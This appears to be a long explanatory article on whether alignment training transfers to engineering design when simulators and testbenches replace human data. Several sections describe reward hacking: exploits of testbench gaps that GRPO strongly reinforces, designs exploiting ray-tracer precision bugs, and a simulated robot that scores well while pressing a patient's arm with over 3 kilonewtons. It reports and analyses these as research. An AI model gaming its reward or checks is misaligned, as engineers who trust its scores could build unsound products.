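# Whether alignment techniques transfer to engineering design without human demonstration data

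## What human examples do in alignment training, and what engineering design offers instead

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what the people who build and use it want. For the language models behind chatbots, most of that work comes after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. A pretrained model does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, and it readily makes up facts. The methods that turned such models into assistants rely heavily on people, who write sample answers, compare the model's answers and notice when something has gone wrong. In engineering design (of computer chips, analog circuits or mechanical parts), far fewer people can do this and far fewer examples exist. But engineers have programs that compute how well a design performs, which conversation mostly lacks. Whether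 the methods developed for conversation work under those conditions is an open question.

### How human data enters training

The template comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned its model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors after a screening test and had them write good answers to prompts, some sent in by customers and others written by the contractors. Human-made examples like these are called demonstrations. The first stage of training used about 13,000 prompts to teach the model to imitate the demonstrations, making it more likely to produce, word by word, what the contractors had written.

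Preference learning asks for less. The contractors no longer had to write anything; they ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual way to fit such a network, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in detail, rests on an old statistical model of paired comparisons known as Bradley–Terry:

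P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If answer a scores 2 and answer b scores 1, the formula predicts that a labeller will pick a about 73% of the time; a gap of 3 raises that to about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss is 0.31 for a pair that the network ranks correctly by one point, and 1.31 if it ranks the pair the wrong way round by the same margin.

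In the last step, the model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the model towards answers that score higher. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model drifts from a reference model, most often the one produced by imitation training. The 31,000 prompts OpenAI used in this step had no human labels.

People still have a role during optimisation, because the learned score is a proxy reward, a number that training maximises in place of the true objective, which is what people want from the answers. Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which the score keeps climbing while real quality peaks and then falls, so somebody has to notice the fall. In early chat models the symptoms were stock phrases, flattery, needless refusals and long answers with little in them, all of which an ordinary reader could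 spot. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the current model and train a new reward model, a loop that Ouyang and colleagues describe as one that can run continuously. Imitation therefore needs examples from people, preference learning needs their comparisons, and optimisation needs their ability to recognise bad answers that receive high scores.

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group of contractors and researchers, not to "human values" in general.

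Recipes have since moved away from handwritten examples. The early standard used around 10,000 demonstrations, mostly human. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million examples, most of them written by other language models. It also added a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, called a verifier, supplies the score instead of a reward model. A verifier for mathematics compares the final answer with a known one. Lambert recounts that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, relied on this kind of training at a much larger scale. Design without demonstrations is therefore an extreme case of this shift. The shift is less complete than it looks, though, because the models that wrote Tülu 3's examples had themselves learned from human text and judgments.

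### What a designer works with

A digital chip begins as a specification, a written statement of what it must do. Engineers turn this into register-transfer-level code, or RTL, usually in the language Verilog. RTL describes how a circuit behaves from one clock tick to the next. A counter, for example, might add one at each tick and return to zero on a reset signal. A program called a testbench feeds inputs to a simulation of the circuit and checks the outputs. Synthesis software then translates the RTL into logic gates, and other tools place and wire the gates on the chip. Engineers judge the result by its power, performance and area, or PPA. In a two-year project for a complex logic chip, writing and checking the RTL alone may take 12 to 14 months, according to an expert interviewed in Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese industry analysis.

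Analog circuits, such as amplifiers and voltage regulators, handle continuously varying signals. The designer picks a topology (which components connect to which) and then a size or value for each component. The standard check is a SPICE simulation, which solves the circuit's equations for voltages and currents and shows, for example, an amplifier's gain (how much it amplifies) at each frequency. These properties interact, so correcting the gain may make the amplifier less stable. *AaLLM* (Habib, Hart and Fayazi, 2026) describes the work as slow, iterative and heavily dependent on expert intuition.

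Mechanical designers work in computer-aided design, or CAD. As *Zero-to-CAD* (2026) describes, a CAD model is often a program, a sequence of editable operations (such as drawing an outline, extruding it by ten millimetres and rounding an edge) that a computer runs to build the part. The sequence preserves the designer's intent, so an engineer who wants a thicker wall can change one number instead of redrawing the shape. To check whether the part will hold, engineers use finite-element analysis, which divides the part into thousands of small pieces, writes equations for the physics linking each piece to its neighbours, and solves them for stress, deformation or heat throughout the part.

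### How scarce the examples are

RTL is valuable intellectual property that companies rarely publish, as Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik (2026) point out in *VeriLadder*, and most professional CAD work is stored in proprietary file formats. Engineers who could label training data are also scarce. Huxiu reports that about 53% of semiconductor companies have difficulty recruiting engineers who know the advanced design tools, and a company that cannot fill its own posts is unlikely to lend its engineers out for labeling.

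Even so, some human demonstration data exists for hardware design. Complete open-source processor cores are public, as is a fair amount of smaller Verilog. *OpenRTLSet* (2026) collects more than 131,000 distinct modules, each linked to its source repository, but reports that open hardware designs are still scarce compared with open software. The bigger problem is that a design can serve as a demonstration only if it comes with the request it answers, and public Verilog seldom does. Dataset builders therefore ask a language model to write the request afterwards. In RTLCoder, a widely used set of about 27,000 pairs, GPT-3.5 wrote both the requests and the code, so a model trained on it imitates another model rather than an engineer.

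When Rajabi and colleagues ran the RTLCoder designs through a synthesis tool, 28% failed to synthesise. For designs that did synthesise, they gave an independent language model only the written requests and used a proof tool to compare its circuits with the originals. The two matched for 26.1% of the designs. After other models had rewritten the requests to fill gaps, such as an unstated reset value, the share rose to 78.2%. Some mismatches may be the independent model's own errors, but such a large improvement from better wording alone suggests that most of the original requests did not fully specify their circuits. Tests are scarcer still, and *RTLSeek* (2026) puts the number of public RTL examples that include a testbench at about one thousand.

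Scarce training data affects results. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) reviews a comparison in which language models passed simulation on 83–88% of tasks in Verilog and on 3–10% in HLS-C, a restricted form of the C language from which tools generate hardware. The reviewers attribute this gap largely to the amount of training data. Part of the gap arose because the HLS-C circuits used start and finish signals that the standard testbenches did not expect.

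Mechanical design has large but incomplete datasets. ABC holds a million CAD models but not the steps that built them. DeepCAD and the Fusion 360 Gallery do record steps, but only for parts made by sketching an outline and extruding it, according to *Text2CAD-Bench* (2026). *CADFS* (2026) has since widened the range from 2 operations to 15, with a large set of what it describes as real-world designs. *KDH-CAD* (2026) questions the million-model collections in general, because they come from random variation of existing models or from novice users, and nobody knows how closely they resemble professional practice. This is a particular problem for imitation, because a model that copies novices well will produce novice designs.

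Datasets for analog circuits are smaller still. *SAFTAC* (2026) used an automated pipeline to assemble 8,626 design tasks across ten circuit types. Its model first learns from examples, then from a reward computed by a chain of programs that check the topology, search for good component values and run a SPICE simulation. These programs take the place of human preferences between designs. Testbenches, synthesis reports and proof tools can do the same in digital design, as can geometry checks and finite-element analysis for mechanical parts.

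By late 2026 AI systems could take a chip from specification to physical layout, though not dependably. In *IC-Atlas*, Wong (2026) ran six AI agents through 396 attempts at 24 digital and 9 analog tasks. Of the final designs, 25.0% of the digital and 35.2% of the analog ones met the functional and physical requirements, and agents often lost a valid design while trying to improve it. On a harder benchmark from Nvidia and the startup ChipAgents, the best agent, running on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. Nevertheless, OpenAI and Synopsys, a leading maker of chip-design software, had begun building a model to operate that software, as Uko reported in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (2026), and OpenAI's own models had helped design a chip that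 went to manufacture. One startup announced a processor architecture designed by AI agents, with 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core in tests before manufacture. Downing reported in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (2026) that the figure fell to 3.83 times on the 15 workloads that the AI had not tuned.

### When the score and the goal part ways

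A simulator's output is a proxy reward just as a reward model's is. It may be a far better proxy. But the people who commissioned an amplifier want one that works in their product for years, and what the training loop sees is a handful of simulated numbers. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of how this goes wrong. Take a policy, meaning a system's rule for choosing what to do (for a design system, its way of turning requests into designs), and write J for the reward it earns on average. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises the proxy while lowering the true objective:

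J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives a reward of 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms, a robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. Switching to the attic alone raises the proxy reward to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1, so this proxy is hackable. If the proxy instead gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, no switch between sets of rooms can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave things out as long as their combined value is no more than that of any single thing it includes.

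Requirements on a chip raise the same problem as the rooms. A score that covers correct output on the tested inputs, speed and area leaves out rare inputs, ageing, heat and how easily another engineer can repair the chip, and there is no reason to expect these omissions to be minor when taken together. Skalse and colleagues mention a real hardware case in which an evolutionary search meant to produce an oscillator instead produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

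Skalse and colleagues prove that, under this strict definition, if a system may choose among all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy can be unhackable only when it or the true reward is constant, which makes the proxy useless for training. Practically every score is therefore hackable in this sense, and knowing this does not tell an engineer whether a given training run will go wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that the condition is too restrictive and propose a different test. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking has occurred if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy did. This is closer to what an engineer would want to know, which is whether optimisation made things worse than they were at the start, but it needs a sensible reference policy. For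 a chatbot, imitation training provides one. Where demonstrations are thin, the reference policy is itself a weak designer, so improving on it is less reassuring. In everyday use, "hacking" is looser than either definition and also covers a rise in the score that brings no benefit.

Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones by the same measure. In reward hacking, the model really does improve by the measure, but the measure is wrong. Testing on new problems will therefore not reveal the fault if the same program scores them.

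### Three questions in one

Whether alignment techniques transfer to engineering design can mean whether the training method still works when a simulator or verifier replaces human demonstrations and comparisons. The test is whether the resulting designs meet the true objective or only score well. Experiments can test this fairly directly, provided there is a better measurement than the one used in training.

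The question of transfer can also mean whether people can still judge the result. Anyone who reads a chatbot's answer can see flattery in it. But a circuit that fails on one input in a billion looks like one that never fails, and the few engineers who might find the fault have limited time to look for it. If this kind of oversight lapsed unnoticed, a training method could still score well on every available measure, and nobody could tell if it stopped working.

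The remaining sense concerns dispositions. A model may learn from conversations to admit mistakes and to do what was meant, not merely what was said, but it may not still behave that way when the task is to design an amplifier and the reward comes from SPICE. Ouyang and colleagues found an early hopeful sign. InstructGPT followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its training data. They wrote that it kept "some alignment even on tasks for which they get very little direct supervision signal". However, they based this on informal probing, and the model had no reward to gain by behaving worse. A design system under heavy optimisation does have reward to gain that way, and its training may also teach habits that carry over from design work to the model's other tasks.

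## How a design system is trained on simulator and verifier scores

When a simulator, test suite or proof tool replaces the reward model in reinforcement learning, people don't have to rank outputs during training. They do most of their work beforehand, when they decide what the tool will measure.

### One pass through the loop

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VeriReason*, built such a loop for digital circuits. They took about 26,500 requests and circuits from RTLCoder, the machine-written dataset described earlier, and removed code that did not parse. They then had GPT-4.1 check the remaining code against the requests and regenerated any that did not match. Software then wrote a testbench for each circuit with at least 100 test vectors, or sets of input values, and recorded the circuit's outputs. The stored circuit became the golden reference, the trusted design whose outputs a new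 circuit has to match.

In each training step, the model receives a specification and writes eight circuits for it. The free simulator Icarus Verilog compiles each one and runs it on the test vectors. A circuit that matches the reference on every vector earns a reward of 2.0. One that parses but gives any wrong output earns between 0.1 and 1.1, depending on how closely its code structure resembles the reference's. Code that does not parse earns 0. The training program then turns the eight rewards into eight adjustments to the model's weights.

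Wang and colleagues used the same testbenches to compute the training reward and to validate the model's final outputs. If a testbench misses a case, a faulty circuit can earn full reward and also pass validation. They also tested the models on VerilogEval, a separate benchmark, which is a better guide to whether the training worked. On VerilogEval's human-written specifications, their seven-billion-parameter model was right on the first attempt 47.9% of the time, up from 23.9% before any of this training.

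### From scores to weight changes

The step from rewards to weights uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method that DeepSeek introduced for mathematics. It compares each attempt only with the other attempts at the same task:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward, the mean and standard deviation are those of its group, and A is the attempt's advantage. Training makes the text of an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage. Training limits this change by capping how far one update can move a probability and by applying the same drift penalty that chatbot developers use.

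Suppose a specification is too hard for the model. Seven of eight attempts fail and score 0. The eighth also fails to meet the specification, but it scores 1 by exploiting a gap in the testbench. The mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The eighth attempt's advantage is therefore 0.875 / 0.331, or about +2.65, and the other seven attempts each get about −0.38.

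In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) shows that if a share p of attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each failure −√(p/(1−p)). On an easy task where seven of eight attempts pass, each pass gets only +0.38. On a hard task where the only pass in eight attempts is a hack, the hack gets +2.65, seven times as much, and there is no honest success to reinforce alongside it. Mroueh also proves, for an idealised version of the method, that repeated updates settle at a success rate above the reference model's, but the proof counts any attempt with a reward of 1 as a success, whether or not the reward was deserved.

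Training can reinforce an exploit only after the model has produced it. If the exploit appears in one of every thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain it, and a group in which every attempt scores 0 provides no training signal. When the exploit first appears, its rarity gives that single attempt the strongest reinforcement, but the overall update on the task is still small. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that the overall update scales with √(p(1−p)), where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed. This factor is 0.33 when one attempt in eight succeeds and peaks at 0.5 when half do, so the overall update grows until the exploit accounts for half of all attempts. This is why a model can quickly learn an exploit on a task it cannot solve honestly.

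Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the gap between scores. If seven attempts score 0.50 and the eighth scores 0.51, the advantages are again about +2.65 and −0.38, so a difference that amounts to simulator noise can move the model as much as a real improvement. Joglekar, Regmi and Shimada (2026) leave out the division in *Ortho2CAD*, which trains a model to turn engineering drawings into CAD programs. With their version, a gap of 0.01 would have almost no effect, but in the testbench example the hack would still be the only attempt that training encouraged, with an advantage of +0.875 against −0.125 for the others.

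### Getting a usable score

Tasks so hard that every attempt fails are a practical problem separate from hacking. To deal with this, Wang and colleagues had a model attempt each specification eight times and kept only the specifications where the average reward was neither very low nor very high and the attempts differed. After this and the earlier filtering, 1,892 of the original 26,500 specifications remained.

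Partial credit is the other common remedy. In *NeutronGym*, Ding and Do (2026) trained a model to design instruments that guide beams of neutrons for materials research. The simulator traces neutron paths through the proposed instrument and calculates what a detector would record. A design scores 0.25 for valid settings, another 0.25 if a short simulation finishes and another 0.25 if enough neutrons reach the detector. After that, it gets up to 0.5 more depending on how well it meets the physical target. Training with this reward raised an eight-billion-parameter model's success rate on unseen tasks in one family from 11% to 77%. When Ding and Do replaced partial credit with a pass-or-fail reward, the result dropped by 60 points.

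In analog circuit design, partial credit made results worse. *SAFTAC* gives a circuit −1 if it fails a check of its connections, 1 if it meets every target in simulation, and 0 otherwise. Rewarding the fraction of targets met instead lowered the success rate from 71.4% to 61.8%. An amplifier that meets most of its targets may need a different circuit from one that meets them all, so partial credit can lead the model away from a fully successful design. *SAFTAC*'s model had also been through three rounds of supervised training, and by then it probably succeeded often enough to learn without partial credit. In both projects, the researchers had to test the rewards against each other to find out which worked.

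A score can also be wrong because the test never took place. *iCoder-27B* (2026), which describes training a model for industrial code, reports a testbench that tried to open a missing input file before it reached the circuit. In other cases, the installed simulator version supported different language features from those the tests needed. Some testbenches could exit without reporting a result, so a training loop that counted a silent exit as a pass would have rewarded untested designs. The adopted rule gives a reward of 1 only for an explicit message that the circuit passed. A failing verdict scores 0, and runs that produce no verdict even after a retry get a separate code.

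Preference learning can also use testbench results instead of human labels. In *VERIRL*, Teng, Pan and colleagues (2025) had a model write ten circuits for each problem and ran them on five to ten testbenches. They paired a circuit that passed more than 80% of its tests with one that did clearly worse, and trained a reward model on the pairs with the same Bradley–Terry formula that chatbot developers use. The reward model then scored new circuits during reinforcement learning. Its scores approximate the testbench results, which in turn approximate how well a circuit meets the customer's needs.

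Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from Verification*, train the model directly on pairs of circuits, without a reward model, to prefer the circuit that passes more tests. They chose this method partly because models learn to exploit explicit rewards. But the preferences still depend on the testbench, so any gap in it affects what the model learns. GPT-4o wrote the testbenches. When the expected outputs disagreed with the original circuit, the procedure changed the testbench until the circuit passed, which made any bug in that circuit part of the expected behaviour.

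### Weight training, test-time training and frozen search

All the systems described so far use scores to train a model that will later design other things. The same scores can also guide a search for one particular design. *SiliconGym* (2026) offers a shared environment for both uses in chip design.

The simplest kind of search leaves the model's weights unchanged. A program stores the designs made so far, shows the model one of them with the tool's report, and prompts it for a better version. Joglekar and colleagues built such a loop around GPT 5.5. The model writes a CAD program and, if it does not run, repairs it up to five times. Software then draws the resulting part, and the model compares the drawing with the original and revises the program. After two rounds of revision, the model chooses the best version. On one standard set of parts, the results overlapped with the true shapes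 by 0.82 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. A much smaller model that they had trained with reinforcement learning reached 0.56. For a company with access to a frontier model, training a specialized model may not be worth the effort.

Test-time training combines search with weight updates. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alpha-RTL*, start with a working circuit and train the model on that circuit alone, to make it smaller, faster and less power-hungry. The method keeps a pool of candidate designs and at each step picks four to build on, using a rule from game-playing programs:

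PUCT(s) = Q(s) + c · σ · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + N(s))

Q(s) is the best reward the search has reached in one step from design s. The rest of the formula is a bonus for exploration. P(s) favours designs that rank high in the pool, σ is the spread of rewards in the pool, and c is a constant. T counts all the designs the search has built on so far, and N(s) counts how often it has built on s or its descendants, so a neglected design gradually gains priority. The model writes several new versions of each chosen design, the tools score them, and the method uses the scores to update both the pool and the model's weights. After 100 steps, it returns the best design it found.

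The reward adds 0.1 for correct syntax, 1 for passing simulation and 10 × M_ref / M, where M is the design's area × delay × power and M_ref is the same product for the original circuit. A design that fails one stage doesn't reach the next. A design that passes both checks earns 11.1 if its product equals the original's and 21.1 if its product is half that.

Since only the best design counts, Zhou and colleagues replace GRPO's advantage with one that grows exponentially with reward. At its standard setting, their formula gives the one hack in the earlier group an advantage of about +10.8 and each of the seven failures about −0.6. A search for record designs is therefore even more vulnerable to a single false score.

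On 44 benchmark circuits, the method reduced the product of area, delay and power by a geometric mean of 65.1%, against 26.1% for the best earlier agent with frozen weights. The earlier agents used a different model, GPT-4o-mini, so this compares whole systems. Some of the individual gains also look too good. For an 8-bit adder, a small and thoroughly studied circuit, the product fell by 98.6%, while all three rival agents produced designs worse than the original. A measurement error seems more likely than a roughly 70-fold improvement, and Zhou and colleagues report that their timing tool gave a delay of 0 picoseconds for a few designs. Such extreme results weigh heavily in a geometric mean. The arithmetic mean reductions were 47% and 19%.

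The result for one unit of the XuanTie C910, a commercial-grade processor core, is easier to believe. The unit finds the leading digit of a number. The original design checks 24 positions in one chain, while the best new version splits them into six groups of four, which reduces the delay by 40% and the area by 32%. The new circuit matched the original on about 1,050 test inputs, though Zhou and colleagues did not prove the two equivalent.

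When they froze the model and drew 3,200 independent samples for this unit, none was correct, and they credit the weight updates with the difference. But the pool of earlier designs seems to matter too. Without it, standard GRPO updates also produced nothing correct, and the full update rule reduced area times delay by only 13.3%, compared with 45.3% with the pool. They did not report a run that combined frozen weights with the pool, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the training itself contributed.

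The choice of method also affects where an exploit ends up. Training on many specifications stores it in the model, which may then use it on every later design. Test-time training restarts from the same model for each new circuit, so the damage is limited to one product. In frozen search, the exploit exists only as a candidate in the pool, where an engineer can read and reject it.

### How much imitation survives

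Most of these systems still begin by copying examples. In *RA-CAD*, Yan, He and colleagues (2026) call reinforcement learning from scratch "unreliable" for CAD, where one wrong parameter can stop a program from running. Their model first learns by imitation from pairs of descriptions and CAD programs. It then learns by reinforcement to write a program, run it, criticise the result and rewrite it, for up to five rounds. Every program it produced was invalid without the imitation stage, 90% were invalid with imitation alone, and about 1% were invalid with both stages.

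The relative contributions of imitation and reinforcement learning vary between systems. In *VeriReason*'s largest Qwen model, imitation accounted for 19.5 of the 24 points gained on human-written specifications, and reinforcement learning for the other 4.5. *SAFTAC* used 5,837 supervised examples in three stages to teach the model to describe circuits, fill in missing components and repair failed designs. GPT-5.4 wrote the example repairs. The thousands of design tasks in *SAFTAC* come from only 114 distinct circuits, whose connections and labels people had checked. A small amount of human design work can apparently provide many training tasks when a simulator generates different targets from it.

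Joglekar and colleagues went further and ran the reinforcement stage without any example code. The model saw a drawing, wrote a program and earned a reward equal to the overlap between its part and the target part. Average overlap on the training dataset's test parts rose from 0.37 to 0.56, and overlap also improved on a dataset the model had never seen. However, the starting model had already learned from about 147,000 drawings paired with CAD code from another dataset, and people had designed the target parts. Human examples therefore still shaped the reinforcement stage through the reward, which measured only how well the shapes matched.

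Ding and Do came closest to doing without design examples. They started with an ordinary released language model and took its targets from hidden designs generated by software. When they tried imitation by training the model on its own successful designs, it got worse in all three attempts. However, people had fixed the layout of every instrument beforehand, so the model chose only the numbers. Zhou and colleagues also used an ordinary released model for the C910 unit, with no supervised warm-up, but every prompt contained the original engineers' code. Reinforcement learning can therefore replace imitation for part of the work, but none of these experiments shows it replacing human designs altogether.

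### Where human judgment still enters

People, or models acting for them, still write the specification, choose and weight the terms of the score, set the constraints, accept the simulator's assumptions, and decide whether to use the result.

A poorly chosen target can make a task meaningless. In an early version of *NeutronGym*, the targets were so easy that untrained models met 80–93% of them. Four later task designs failed because a fixed answer, a rule that copied numbers from the prompt, or a broad class of designs could solve them. Ding and Do now accept a family of tasks only if no fixed answer solves more than about 20% of its tasks, and they acknowledge that this threshold is a choice.

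The weights in a score reflect preferences about the product. Multiplying area, delay and power treats halving any one of them as equally valuable, which may suit a data centre but be wrong for a hearing aid. Omissions from the score matter as much as the weights. Zhou and colleagues had no power figures for the C910 unit and scored only area times delay, so higher power use would not have lowered a design's score.

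Constraints rule out designs that would otherwise score well. When the goal is to maximise beam intensity, *NeutronGym* rejects any design that is more than 10% over a limit set by neutron beam physics, a check that required someone to know the limit and think of testing for it.

The simulator's scores depend on assumptions, such as the manufacturing process and the operating conditions. When Zhou and colleagues measured the benchmark's original circuits with their own tools, their results typically differed from published figures by 0.6% for area, 8.2% for delay and 31.3% for power. An optimiser using either set of power figures will treat them as exact.

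The last step is deciding whether to accept a design. The loop returns the design that scored highest, and an engineer has to judge whether that score is good enough evidence to build it. Zhou and colleagues name a formal equivalence check as the natural next step for their circuits. The engineer also needs to know which tests were used in training, since passing those again adds no new evidence.

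## Designs that exploit errors in a physics simulator

Every simulator contains approximations, and most contain bugs. These rarely matter much to an engineer checking one design, because an ordinary design rarely triggers them. A search that scores hundreds of designs and keeps the best is more vulnerable to these errors, because a design moves to the top of the ranking when a bug inflates its score.

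### Floating solar panels

A flat solar panel collects little in the early morning and late afternoon, when sunlight strikes it at a shallow angle. Bernardi, Ferralis and colleagues (2011), in *Solar Energy Generation in Three Dimensions*, stood the cells upright by building a small cube, open at the top and covered with cells inside and out. On a June day the cube generated 2.25 watt-hours, compared with 1.22 for a flat panel with the same footprint.

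In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) at Google used automated search to look for shapes that outperform the cube. They gave the earlier paper to Antigravity, Google's coding agent, which found the original simulation code, got it running and reproduced the results for the flat panel and the cube. A second system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), then searched for better shapes. In ERA, a language model receives a program that generates a shape, along with the shape's performance results, and writes a modified program. The output is a list of triangular panels, with nine numbers giving the coordinates of each panel's corners.

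The simulator calculates the energy the panels absorb on one clear day, 21 June in Boston. At six-minute intervals through the day, it works out the sun's position, divides each panel into small cells and traces a ray from the centre of each cell towards the sun. If the ray hits another panel, the cell is in shade. Otherwise, the program calculates how much light the cell absorbs at that angle and follows the reflected light for one bounce. The day's total is the score. The calculation does not account for gravity or for whether the panels touch one another.

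The first searches returned designs that scored about four times as high as the flat panel. Some of their panels floated unattached near the top of the permitted volume, and light passed underneath them to reach the panels below. Antigravity identified the problem and proposed a connectivity check. The check starts with the triangles that touch the ground and repeatedly adds every triangle that shares a corner with one already reached. A design with any unreached triangles gets a heavy penalty. A panel hanging by a single corner would still pass, because the check doesn't test strength.

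The next search also produced high-scoring designs, this time with slivers less than a millimetre across and panels stacked almost on top of each other. The ray tracer calculates whether a ray hits a panel with limited numerical precision, so it missed hits across such tiny gaps. In the simulation, light therefore passed through solid panels, and several panels could collect the same sunlight. As a second patch, Brenner and colleagues added penalties for overlapping panels and enforced the limits of the permitted volume, since some designs had also avoided shading by having panels outside it.

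They set the procedure out as a loop of five steps:

1. ERA proposes shapes.
2. The simulator scores them.
3. Antigravity and the human expert running the search examine the results and separate real improvements from physically impossible ones.
4. Antigravity writes a patch, either to the simulator or to the constraints on the design.
5. ERA starts a new search with the patched code.

### What was left after the repairs

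With the patches in place, the best design was a box open to the south with a dividing wall inside. It produced 2330.5 milliwatt-hours in the simulated day, 2.9% more than the cube's 2265.3. Both had a panel area of up to five times the footprint.

That is 2.3 times the flat panel's output, well below the factor of four from the first searches, but the area limits differ between runs. Brenner and colleagues state a general limit of 800 square metres, twice the footprint of a 20 by 20 metre roof, and then use limits of three, five and twenty times the footprint for the final searches. So the drop from four to 2.3 does not reliably show how much the exploits added to the output.

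Under the loosest limit, twenty times the footprint, the best design the search found was a dense grid of 50 panels. It produced 2314.1 milliwatt-hours, slightly less than the winner under the five-times limit. The looser limit also allows every design with five times the footprint, so its best possible design can't be worse, and the search probably missed it. Brenner and colleagues instead take the lower output as a hint of a physical ceiling, because crowded panels shade one another.

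It is harder to tell whether the 2.9% gain is real. Bernardi and colleagues compared their simulator's predictions with measurements of the objects they built. It predicted 2.27 watt-hours for the cube, which produced 2.25, and 1.01 for the flat panel, which produced 1.22. The cube therefore generated 2.25 times as much energy as the flat panel in simulation, but only 1.84 times as much on the roof. They attributed the close match for the cube to errors that happened to cancel, and wrote that discrepancies of 5–15% are "not uncommon". The simulator's errors are probably more alike for two boxes of similar shape than for a box and a flat panel, so a 2.9% difference could still appear in built versions. But the gain is smaller than the simulator's known error, so someone would have to build the new design to confirm it.

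Brenner and colleagues call the cube in the comparison human-designed, but a genetic algorithm had already produced an open-topped box in earlier work by Bernardi's group.

### Who noticed

Brenner and colleagues credit Antigravity with spotting the floating panels. They write only that the sliver exploit emerged "on closer examination", without saying whose. Because the agent and a human expert share the job of detecting exploits in their loop, we can't tell from this case whether the agent could have managed alone, or how many exploits both of them missed.

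The first fault is also easier for a person to find than the second, because a picture of the design shows panels floating in the air. The second design's slivers are less than a millimetre wide and barely show up in a picture, and discovering that light passes through them requires inspecting the ray tracer. In both cases the implausibly high score was a reason to look, whereas an exploit that raised the score by only 3% would have looked like the modest improvement everyone hoped for.

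Work on simulated robots gives some idea of how well people can judge a result by looking at it. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), language models wrote and revised the reward functions that trained the robots, and two of the researchers then watched videos and rated whether each robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on tasks such as pressing a button, but at 0.36 on patient-care tasks. The researchers attribute the lower correlation partly to quantities that are hard to see on video, such as contact force. One robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The study is small, with only two raters, but an engineer who inspects a rendering of a bracket has the same difficulty because stress isn't visible either.

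### Why selection finds simulator errors

A search that chooses the highest-scoring designs can return ones that depend on simulator bugs, even if the search is not designed to find bugs and the simulator is right on average.

Take 1,000 candidate designs whose true qualities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The simulator adds an error to each, drawn from an identical bell curve and unrelated to the quality, and the engineer sees only the sum:

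score = quality + error

The scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the winning score is about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a score. The winner's true quality is therefore about 2.3, and the other 2.3 is error. The simulator's errors average zero across all 1,000 candidates, but the top candidate ranked first partly because its error was large and in its favour. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

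In this example the winner is still a good design, although the best of the 1,000 would have been worth about 3.2. How good it is depends on how widely the errors spread compared with the qualities:

expected quality of the winner = score × σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

Here σ_q and σ_e are the standard deviations of quality and error. If σ_e is three times σ_q, the winner scores about 10.3 but has a true quality of about 1.0. A long optimisation tends to raise the ratio of σ_e to σ_q, because the remaining candidates become more alike in quality while the simulator's errors don't shrink as much. The last few per cent of a reported gain are therefore the least trustworthy.

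Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove a general limit for errors with light tails, meaning extreme errors are about as rare as on a bell curve, or rarer. If the errors average zero, the winner among N candidates is overrated by at most 2σ√(ln N) on average, where σ measures the spread of the errors. With σ = 1, this limit is 5.3 for a thousand candidates and 7.4 for a million, so searching a thousand times as many candidates raises the limit by only about 40%.

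Bugs behave differently because most designs never trigger a given bug, but the few that do can gain an enormous false bonus, which gives the errors a heavy tail. Suppose that in the example one candidate in 1,000, regardless of its quality, gets an extra 20 points from a bug. A search of 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one such design, which will then win even though it is usually mediocre. Searching 1,000 candidates instead of 100 therefore makes the outcome worse. The winner's average true quality falls from about 1.6 to about 1.0, because a search of 100 seldom includes a design that triggers the bug.

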